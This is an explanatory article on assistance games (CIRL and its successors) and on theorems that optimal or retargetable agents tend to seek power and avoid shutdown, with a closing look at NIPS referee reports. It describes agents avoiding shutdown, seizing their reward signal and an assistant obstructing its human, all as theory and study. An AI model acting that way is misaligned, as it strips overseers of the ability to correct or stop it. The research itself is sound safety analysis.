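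### From two players to one

An optimal policy pair is a rule for the human and a rule for the robot that together give the highest expected total reward. Finding one is extremely hard in general, because when each player sees things the other doesn't, each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. The running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially. In a CIRL game, however, the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start.

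Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this in their first theorem. They imagined a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator assigns the robot an action and gives the human a rule specifying an action for every possible θ. The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from her action. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for one decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. Its hidden states are the combinations of a world state and a value of θ. For every policy pair in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

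The robot therefore does not need to remember the whole history of the game, because some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This lets researchers solve small games with ordinary POMDP methods.

With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential factor. Since the human knows θ, an algorithm can work out her best action for each value separately, which means comparing three actions ten times. The method also works for a human who is not perfectly rational. Larger games remained out of reach because tracking a belief over many steps itself takes a lot of computation.

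### Teaching and demonstrating

The paper's other two theorems are about apprenticeship, in which a human first demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. According to one of them, the robot, once alone, should act as if θ equaled the average of its belief. This equivalence is also why the robot with a 60 percent guess about the kitchen behaved like one with fixed rewards.

In the office-supplies example, let m be the mean of the robot's belief about θ. In expectation, 90 paperclips are worth 90m to the human, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50 whatever m is. The robot therefore makes 50 of each if m is between 4/9 and 5/9, 90 staples if m is lower, and 90 paperclips if m is higher.

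The human moves first. An expert who considers only her own round makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. If a robot expects this behavior and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, she earns 1.02 in her own round and the robot's 90 staples bring 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one staple and one paperclip, she earns only 1, but the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51, which is about 4 more.

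Making one of each leads to a total of 51 for every θ, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples if θ is above 41/92, about 0.446, and by symmetry better than two paperclips if θ is below 51/92, about 0.554. If the robot knows the human is choosing this way, its average estimate of θ is still 0.5 after seeing one of each and is about 0.22 after seeing two staples, so it has no reason to change its responses.

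This example proves the third theorem, that in some apprenticeship games the human's best response to a robot running IRL is not to act as an expert. The benefit of teaching is small here. Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 with the expert's demonstration and about 69.27 with teaching. It would be about 69.28 if the robot already knew θ. Teaching removes nearly all of the loss caused by the robot's ignorance, but that loss was only 0.4 percent.

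One referee, in the reports NIPS (2016) published, asked whether the result depends on the human and robot having different abilities. In this example it does. If the robot could make only 45 of each instead of 50, its output would be in the same proportions as the human's, the mixed option would never beat the better of the other two, and she would gain nothing by teaching. The theorem is still true because it claims only that such games exist, but it doesn't show how common or important they are.

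### The grid experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task where human and robot have the same abilities. The human first steers the robot around a grid, starting from the middle, while the robot's software observes. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward depends on three or ten features, each centred on a place that both players know. The hidden θ gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1, so being near a feature can raise or lower the reward.

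The robot used a standard IRL method that assumes a noisy expert. The simulated human behaved either as an expert, who collects as much reward as possible during the demonstration, or as a teacher. The teacher chose the path with the highest value of

φ(path)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(path)‖²

where φ(path) measures how much of each feature the path encounters, φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see on average from somebody with her θ, and η sets the balance between the two terms. She therefore gave up some reward on the way to make her path more typical of her preferences. In the paper's illustration the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. The teacher visits both good areas, and the robot infers a much better map.

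Each kind of human faced the same 500 random values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the robot's regret (the reward it lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ) and two kinds of distance between the estimated and true reward functions. The teacher did better on all three measures, with F statistics above 962 and p below 0.0001. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but these statistics don't measure its size. On the two distance measures, the gap was larger with three features than with ten, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to three features being easier to teach.

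A second experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate level of rationality. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the human's path. One that expects perfect behaviour finds many reward functions that fit the same path equally well, so the human cannot show it which one is correct.

No people took part in either experiment, and the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was running. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, suggests that in complicated robot tasks people may find it easier to demonstrate near-optimal behaviour than to teach optimally, a question that neither experiment can settle.

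### The definition and the theorems

The three theorems describe how to compute an optimal pair of policies, how the robot should act after the lesson, and why an expert demonstration may be a poor lesson. None is about a machine escaping control, and none establishes that a robot playing the game is safe. The conference programme lists the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues under ranking and preference learning, game theory and active learning, which fits the theorems better than it fits Wiener's warning.

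In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell justifies CIRL by arguing that AI researchers took a definition of intelligence that suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and applied it to machines, which are not. He argues that a better definition would have machines pursue our objectives. Researchers in AI, economics and control theory usually assume that somebody supplies the objective from outside, and under his definition this becomes the special case in which somebody has written the objective down completely and correctly. CIRL games, which Russell now calls assistance games, formalize this definition.

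Russell's (2017) slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, lay out the research plan that follows from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers define a formal problem that the robot solves "arbitrarily well", prove that the human is better off with such a robot, and then move the framework "gradually towards reality". The first theorems are about paperclips and staples, but that matters little under this plan because later researchers will keep the problem statement. Choosing the right problem also matters more as machines improve, because a more capable machine solves the wrong problem more thoroughly.

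Russell's slides give an example of how the change of definition can affect an agent's behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that can seize control of its reward signal has a strong incentive to do so. If the signal is instead a human action that carries information about the true reward, seizing it only destroys information the agent needs.

Russell also credits the 2016 paper with showing that, under certain assumptions about the robot's prior, a robot that solves the game has non-negative value to humans. None of the numbered theorems states this, but a version of it follows if the robot has the option of doing nothing. The available policy pairs then include the human acting alone beside an idle robot, so the best pair must be at least as good. This holds only on average over the prior, so a person with unusual preferences could still be worse off, and there is no guarantee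 if the prior is wrong.

### What the game takes for granted

Critics object that the CIRL game, like the off-switch game, takes the robot's beliefs about human values and behaviour as given, and that these are the difficult part. Suppose the designers wrongly believe that everybody prefers paperclips, and give the robot a prior that spreads θ evenly between 0.6 and 1. A woman whose θ is 0.1 makes two staples. Whatever she does, the robot's average estimate of θ cannot fall below 0.6, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 9 to her, instead of 90 staples, which are worth 81. The robot has acted correctly given its prior. The definition of the game rules this situation out, because θ is drawn from the robot's prior, but it could happen in a real office.

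In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell traced many failures of this kind to missing features. For instance, a social media company measures how much people engage with its site but has no measure of how much they regret it.

The robot also needs a correct account of how people act on their preferences, including their mistakes. Hadfield-Menell compared two extremes. If the robot assumes only that people roughly do what they want, it learns slowly, but its errors are bounded. If human and robot agree on a code, such as particular squares of a maze standing for particular reward functions, the human can tell the robot almost anything, but a slight mismatch between their codes could make the robot minimize what she wants. The optimal policy pair avoids this mismatch by assuming a coordinator who tells both players what to do. The 2016 paper acknowledges that programming the human in this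 way is "clearly infeasible in reality" and leaves to future research how two independent players would come to understand each other. The teaching theorem assumes less, requiring only that the human respond optimally to a robot running a known algorithm.

Researchers have relaxed some of the other assumptions. Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who does not know θ at the start and learns her preferences by trying things. If she came from a place without tea or coffee, for example, a robot that treated her first choice of drink as a settled preference would serve her badly.

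Hadfield-Menell claims less for assistance games than Russell does. He called them "first and foremost" an analytical tool and said that building a current system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself, because today's methods cannot track the necessary uncertainty. He also described a motive for the 2016 paper that does not appear in it. People cannot imagine every situation a machine might face, so they can tell it only so much about their goals, and he thinks a machine should be more careful about changing the world when it has been told less. He said this was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". This is one co-author's recollection several years later, but it is direct testimony that the reaction expected from referees affected which part of the argument went into the paper.

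### Solving larger assistance games

Until recently, researchers had mostly solved assistance games with about ten possible reward functions or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., ICML 2025) introduced one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid in which each position holds one of ten block types, including air, and θ is the finished house. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake.

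Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human and trained an assistant to respond to it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant's early guesses about the house were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly. They warned that this change could be dangerous because the human and the assistant no longer share a reward, and the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

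AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero requires known rules and a known score, but in an assistance game the human's next action and the reward depend on the hidden θ. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the human's next action and the block type at every position in the finished house, and plans with these predictions. In 1,000 test games with new houses, the simulated human alone completed 70.8 percent of the house with 200 block actions. With the best PPO assistant, the pair completed 74.1 percent and the human took 191 actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8 percent and the human took 158.

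Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their method with imitations of how companies build current assistants, using a more capable simulated human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained to predict human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Further trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
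| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built houses with different assistants in random order. They rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the one that imitated an expert 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, after someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove the others. The study did not include an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that assistance games are supposed to replace, because Laidlaw and colleagues could not easily apply it to this task.

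Laidlaw and colleagues found that assistants performed worst when trained with two human models that build almost optimally, which is close to what the 2016 theory assumes about people. One of these models finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

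Minecraft also removes the part of the problem critics worry about most, since the experimenters have the plan of the house and can count the wrong blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for chatbots in which θ would be a written description of a task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions and to have less reason to deceive, because fooling the user would not fool the judge. Their proposal depends on the simulated user resembling real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects how well an assistant works with people.

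Lazarski and Fisac (2026) return to the topic of teaching in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small tower. One target shape needs the next block at the side, and the other needs a block at the side and another on top, in either order. The robot starts with probability b on the first shape and sees the human place a block at the side. Ordinary IRL then gives the first shape a new probability of at most 2b/(1 + b), because somebody who wanted the second shape would have done the same half the time. If b is 0.2, the result is only 0.33. Whenever b is below one third, the robot builds the second shape whatever the human does.

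A robot that expects to be taught can infer that a block at the side means the first shape, because somebody who wanted the second would have avoided confusion by building upwards. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning reaches an optimal solution after one round for a class of games in which every goal has a distinguishing action. Other researchers have objected that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. Their evidence is a block-building simulation, so the disagreement about real people remains open.

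*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who repeatedly play the same small game while the human's preferences change. Even with ten possible preferences and three actions per player, there are about 1.6 million policy pairs. The paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms that provably approach a fixed fraction, 1 − 1/e or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The algorithms' shortfall from this fraction, per round, halves each time the number of rounds grows by a factor of 16, or by a factor of four if the players agree on a code in advance.

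The theorem still assumes that the human follows a prescribed algorithm, although the first paper, ten years earlier, described programming the human as infeasible. It also assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round, whereas Russell wrote in his 2017 slides that the reward signals a real machine receives "are not actual rewards".

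## The power-seeking theorems

Whereas the off-switch game and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning formalize Russell's proposed solution, the power-seeking theorems formalize the problem, Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues, was first drafted in 2019 and published at NeurIPS in 2021. It responds to some established researchers who had argued in public that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human motives onto them. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, for example, wrote that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. The paper replies that no instinct is necessary. In many environments, an agent that keeps running can reach more outcomes than one that stops, and for most goals this alone makes it optimal to keep running.

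### Four orderings out of six

The household robot from the earlier example can press its off button at its dock or roll into the hall, which leads to the kitchen and the garden. The theorems require one change to this model. The off state, the kitchen and the garden no longer end the episode. Instead, the robot stays forever in whichever one it reaches and collects that state's reward at every step. Rolling into the hall is now a way of waiting, because the robot passes up the off state, which it could reach at once, and can still choose between the kitchen and the garden.

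Suppose we draw a reward for each state uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A patient robot, whose γ is close to 1, cares almost only about its final state, where it will spend nearly all its time. Each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them lie behind the hall, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

A robot that ignores everything beyond the next step compares only the off state and the hall, so waiting is optimal half the time. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, pressing the button is worth R(off) per step, and waiting is worth (1 − γ)R(hall) + γ max(R(kitchen), R(garden)). A single random reward averages 1/2 and the larger of two averages 2/3, so the chance that waiting is optimal is 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0.9 it is 65 percent.

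For the patient robot, the two-thirds figure does not depend on drawing rewards uniformly. It also holds when we assign any three different values, such as 10, 5 and 0, to the final states in every possible order.

| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Press the button |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Press the button |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Wait |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Wait |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Wait |
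| 0 | 5 | 10 | Wait |

Waiting is better in four of the six orderings. Only the position of the largest value matters, so the count is the same for any three distinct values.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals in general, following philosophers who treat power as a capacity. In an MDP, a goal is a reward function R. The optimal value V*(s, γ) measures how well an agent can achieve it from a state s, since it is the expected discounted total that an optimal policy would collect. POWER averages this value over many reward functions and normalizes it:

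POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it gets whatever it does next. The factor in front cancels the growth of the total discounted reward as γ approaches 1, so when rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest of n draws is n/(n + 1) on average. The off state leads to one future, so its POWER is 1/2. The hall leads to two futures and has POWER 2/3. For a patient robot, the dock leads to all three and has POWER 3/4.

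An action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. Rolling into the hall therefore seeks POWER compared with pressing the button. The definition applies to two actions at one moment, and a policy can gain POWER at one step and give it up at the next. When the robot turns from the hall into the kitchen, its POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Turner and colleagues compare this to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it.

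POWER also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If the robot has to travel ten steps down a corridor to reach the hall, its POWER at the start of the corridor is only about 0.56 at γ = 0.9. A state that offers three final outcomes after a one-step delay has more POWER than a state that offers two immediately only if γ is above 2/3. Counting reachable states would miss a related difference, between states the agent can stay in and states it can only pass through.

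The definition assumes that the agent will play optimally from each state, which sometimes gives odd results. Anyone can fill in next week's winning lottery numbers, so some policy wins the lottery, but it would be strange to say that everyone has the power to win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues offer a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. In an environment with five final states, a patient agent that acts at random has POWER 1/2 under this version. Its POWER rises to 3/4 if it learns how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 if it learns how to reach all five.

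### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues replaced Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" with a count. They define a reward function's orbit as the set of all versions produced by shuffling its values among the states. One action is optimal for *most reward functions* if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative.

Suppose the kitchen has reward 1 and the other four states have 0. This reward function has five versions, one for each state where the 1 could go. Waiting is better in the three versions where the 1 is in the hall, the kitchen or the garden. Pressing the button is better in the one version where it is in the off state. If it is at the dock, the two moves tie because the robot has already collected it.

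This meaning of "most" is weaker than the everyday one, since an even split satisfies it. It is also demanding, because it has to hold for every reward function's orbit. It counts goals and does not measure how often a designer would choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the goals of real systems would not be a random selection from an orbit.

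The same definition applies to probability distributions over reward functions. If a distribution treats all states alike, shuffling the states does not change it, so its orbit has one member. "Most" then refers to ordinary probability, like the two thirds in the robot's house.

### A relabelled copy

The robot's house is simple enough to work through by hand. For larger environments, Turner and colleagues need a condition they can check without finding an optimal policy for any reward function. They use a symmetry between the futures that two actions make available.

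Each policy produces a list of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. The policy's total reward is the sum of each state's time multiplied by its reward, so two policies with the same list have the same total reward under every reward function. An action's available futures are the lists for all policies that begin with it. The symmetry condition holds if some relabelling of the states turns every future available through one action into a future available through the other. The second action's futures then contain a relabelled copy of the first action's futures, and may contain more.

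The original house doesn't quite satisfy this, because the off state is one step away and the rooms are two. Suppose the button starts a countdown that lasts one step. The robot can now go from the dock through the countdown to the off state, or through the hall to the kitchen or the garden. If we swap the labels "countdown" and "hall", and "off" and "kitchen", the route through the button becomes the route to the kitchen. The futures available through the hall therefore include a copy of the one available through the button, plus the garden.

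The proof then swaps rewards between states. For example, a reward function that strictly favours the button might give 3 to the countdown, 10 to off, 4 to the hall, 5 to the kitchen and 0 to the garden. Swapping the rewards in the same way as the labels gives 4 to the countdown, 5 to off, 3 to the hall and 10 to the kitchen. The route through the button is now worth what the kitchen route was worth before, and vice versa, so the robot should now wait.

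Every reward function that favours the button has a partner like this that favours waiting. Making the same swap again restores the original, so no two reward functions share a partner. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favour waiting as favour the button. The argument does not work in the other direction, because if the garden has the highest reward by a wide margin, the swap leaves that reward in place and waiting is still optimal.

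The result on keeping options open applies when one action's futures contain a relabelled copy of another's and the agent can reach the states involved only through these two actions. The action with more futures is then optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate, and it leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions.

### Shutdown as one outcome among many

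Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, where different routes take different amounts of time. Turner and colleagues obtained a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. That average depends only on which state, or repeating cycle of states, the agent ends up in, so the route there doesn't matter. If one set of these long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another set, most reward functions have an optimal policy that ends up in the larger set.

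A corollary covers shutdown. If the agent could stay forever in a given state, and could also stay forever in some other state, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up somewhere other than the given state. So if that state represents being switched off, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. An early draft applied this to a small grid from Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which the agent can settle in any of 11 states, one of which represents shutdown. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions.

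Omohundro's prose argument assumed that resisting shutdown takes little effort, but the theorem does not. Turner and colleagues point out that if an agent will be shut down unless it acts to prevent this, a sufficiently patient agent will still do so for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated the action. Even if the robot has to travel down a thousand-step corridor to reach the hall, with γ close enough to 1 the journey matters very little compared with what comes after it. The theorem drops one premise by strengthening another, since it needs an agent with almost unlimited patience and Omohundro did not.

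The fraction also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, a division the proof takes as given. If shutdown is one state and the kitchen is another, two thirds of reward functions favour staying on. If the modeller distinguishes a hundred ways to arrange the kitchen, almost all reward functions do. But the modeller could also divide shutdown into many states, for example by recording where the robot was standing when it was shut down.

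The model also has only one agent. The prose argument covers resources, copying and conflict with people, but here POWER means the agent's own access to good futures. Turner and colleagues left for later work the question of when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

### When more options are not better

Turner and colleagues gave counterexamples to the idea that an agent always does better with more options, so the result is not a tautology. In one, the agent chooses between a state with access to three final outcomes and a state with access to only two of the same three. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, the first state has POWER 3/4 and the second 2/3. But going to the second state is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. If either of its two outcomes is the best, the agent does better to go there directly than to take a detour through the first state, which adds only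 an option it won't use.

An early draft had a different counterexample. The agent can go up to a state where it then stays forever, or go right, through two intermediate states, to a choice between two final states, so going right leaves more options. The rewards come from a distribution in which high values are more common than low ones (the chance of a reward below x is x²). At a discount rate of 0.12, the draft put the chance that going up is optimal at about 91 percent.

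That figure appears to be wrong. Going up is worth the same single reward at every step. Going right is worth 0.88 times the reward of the first intermediate state, plus 0.1056 times that of the second, plus 0.0144 times the larger of the two final rewards. The chance that a single reward is at least y is 1 − y², so the chance that going up is optimal is 1 minus the average of the square of that sum. The average is about 0.491, which gives 51 percent, so 0.91 may be a misprint for 0.51. The counterexample still holds because 51 percent is more than half, but it shows only a slight tendency against keeping options open, while the draft's figure suggested an overwhelming one.

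This tendency arises because the agent going right passes through several states, and a weighted average of several rewards is less likely to be very high than a single reward. The same thing happens in the original house, without the countdown. Suppose three of the five states have reward 1, one has 0.95 and one has 0, with γ at 0.9. Of the 20 ways to arrange these rewards, nine favour pressing the button, seven favour waiting and four are ties. Waiting gives a high return only if the hall and a room both have high rewards, while pressing the button requires only one high-reward state. For a robot with this discount factor, the claim about most reward functions is false in the original house but becomes true if the button has a countdown.

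These conditions matter for the argument the theorems were written to support. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which has its own formalization of power, argues that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis.

### From optimal to retargetable

Turner and colleagues listed two large gaps between their results and real systems. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, mainly addressed the second gap. They noticed that the shuffling proof hardly uses optimality. It only requires that changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one outcome to another.

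In their example, Pac-Man is next to a ghost. He dies if he goes left, and can end up with a cherry or an apple if he goes right. This is the patient robot's choice again, with one outcome on one side and two on the other. Let f be any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of ending up in each set of outcomes. The procedure is *retargetable* from death to fruit if some fixed shuffle turns every parameter that makes death more likely than fruit into one that makes fruit more likely than death.

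To quantify this, Turner and Tadepalli require n different shuffles. Each must redirect the procedure and produce an allowed parameter, and no two may produce the same parameter. Every parameter that leads to death then has n partners of its own that lead to fruit, so in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour fruit as favour death. Swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives n = 2, which accounts for the four orderings that favour fruit and the two that favour death. The result also settled a conjecture from the 2021 paper that if one direction leads to 500 times as many options as the other, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

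The result covers seven ways of choosing among outcomes. For four of them, the table gives the probability of avoiding the off state in the robot's house when the three final states have values 10, 5 and 0. Each column represents two of the six orderings of these values.

| How the robot picks its final state | Off worth 10 | Off worth 5 | Off worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
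| The worst one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann: better ones are exponentially more likely | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Satisficing: a random one worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the satisficing row, four orderings are ties, two favour staying on and none favours the button, which meets the definition of "most". The other three rules are to pick at random among equally good outcomes, to draw k outcomes at random and take the best, and to pick at random from a top fraction of the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli also proved a general version for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

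The second row is surprising because an agent that tries to minimize its reward also tends to stay on. An agent that ignores rewards and picks its final state at random stays on two thirds of the time. So "seek" in the paper's title implies nothing about motive. These agents can all reliably reach whatever outcome they pick. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving, where turning the steering wheel at random is very different from driving to a random destination.

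The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always chooses death, whatever its parameter, because such a procedure is not retargetable. It therefore does not rule out designs like the small shutdown module that Carey proposed, if the module's behaviour would not depend on the robot's goal. Turner and Tadepalli also exclude AI systems whose goals are in line with human interests, since people might want such a system to protect itself. They state that their results do not prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

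### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli applied the theorem to a more realistic learning problem, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords and other items. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because its rewards are rare.

The argument begins with the player's first action, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose a procedure picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Whenever it picks down, swapping down's reward with that of any of the other four actions makes it pick that action instead, so at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the others as favour down. The same holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries actions, estimates their rewards and then takes the one with the highest estimate.

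But if the player will die unless it goes down the ladder, an agent that picks by outcomes should usually go down, because most outcomes require staying alive. An agent that picks by immediate actions should usually do something else and die. Both predictions follow from the same theorem. Applying it requires knowing what a change of reward redirects in the agent, which cannot be derived from the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying, and less useful in practice, than retargetability over final outcomes.

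They then consider what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, since there are more rooms, items and scores to combine. If a procedure picks the final screen with the highest reward, leaving the room is optimal for most reward functions over screens. These outnumber the reward functions that favor staying by a factor of roughly the number of screens outside divided by the number inside.

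Real algorithms can't search every possible screen, so how retargetable they are depends partly on how well they explore. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, does not explore well enough to leave the first room. No reward outside the room can affect what it learns, so nobody can retarget it to leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and its reward depends on the items it holds at the end. If it stays in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword will send it out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli think that Go-Explore, which explores much more thoroughly, is probably more retargetable still.

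Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people value algorithms they can direct to many different tasks. On this view, current agents do not resist shutdown in the real world because they cannot yet learn such complicated behaviour. Going from Atari to the real world is an extrapolation, and they label part of it as speculation. They call their analysis of the game itself semi-formal, and the proofs for this one example alone fill an appendix of several pages.

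### Goals that training leaves open

The theorems so far count over all shuffled versions of a goal, but training does not select from them at random, because it rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether the count still favours avoiding shutdown after training has ruled out most goals.

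*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* assumes that a trained agent learns a goal, modelled as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, for example, an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level during training, so its behaviour fits the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

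Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. They argue that training gives no information about the rewards of states the agent never visited, so shuffling these rewards turns one compatible goal into another. If there are enough such shuffles, the 2022 theorem applies within the set of compatible goals.

Suppose the agent can keep returning to some state, and let v be the discounted number of visits it can make there, counted from its next step. If γ is high enough, v is greater than 1. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in the robot's house it receives the off state's reward at every step. If shutting down is optimal, the shutdown reward must be at least v times the other state's reward, so it must be the larger of the two. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down suboptimal, because the agent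 can then collect the larger reward repeatedly.

Each of n such states provides a separate swap, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 percent when n is nine. The number of such states grows with the agent's patience. If the agent can reach a state in k steps and then remain there, v is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, v is greater than 1 for states up to 22 steps away, and at γ = 0.99, for states up to 459 steps away.

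Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, including a finite environment, a high discount factor and rewards that are never negative. The last assumption excludes goals that give a small negative reward at every step, which would give an agent a good reason to shut down. They also assume that training picks a compatible goal at random, with no preference for simple goals or for those similar to what the designers intended. The paper relaxes the 2021 assumption about where goals come from, but it still assumes that a trained agent pursues its learned goal optimally in the new situation. Turner and Tadepalli had removed the assumption of optimal behaviour.

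Another assumption is that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. This ensures that all the states ahead of it are unfamiliar, so the proof can shuffle their rewards freely. The proof also seems to need an assumption that is not on the list, that the agent could not have reached the unfamiliar states from the ones it visited in training. Suppose the household robot could have gone to the garden during training but always turned left into the kitchen. If a shuffle puts a very high reward in the garden, turning left was a mistake, so the resulting goal is not compatible with the robot's training. The robot's choices in training therefore rule out some shuffles, which leaves fewer for the proof to use. CoinRun avoids this problem because an agent in one level cannot walk into another.

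## What the referees checked, and whether the proofs got the papers accepted

Krakovna and Kramar's proof seems to need an assumption that is missing from their list. Finding gaps like this is part of a referee's job. NIPS published all four reviews of one alignment paper, the 2016 paper in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). All four referees chose the same confidence rating, which meant that they had read the whole paper and understood it reasonably well, but not necessarily that they had checked the proofs.

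The review form probably resembled the one from 2014, which had headings for quality, clarity, originality and significance (*Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, 2024). A referee could have given an opinion about dangerous machines under significance.

### Four reviews of one paper

The table sorts the referees' main comments by subject.

| Subject | Comments |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the proofs | Referee 2 found the proofs "a bit hand wavy". Referee 4 thought the proof of Theorem 1 was "either wrong or not clear enough" and the proof of Theorem 3 unsound. |
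| Depth of the theory | Referee 2 thought the results "quite straightforward". Referee 3 did not find them "particularly deep". Referee 4 doubted the paper's technical quality and novelty. |
| Assumptions of the model | Referee 1 asked whether the teaching result needs a human and a robot with different abilities. Referee 2 found it strange that both players know the starting probabilities. Referee 3 wanted a defence of the solution concept, since a game can have several equilibria. Referee 4 doubted that the assumption of an expert demonstrator holds in practice. |
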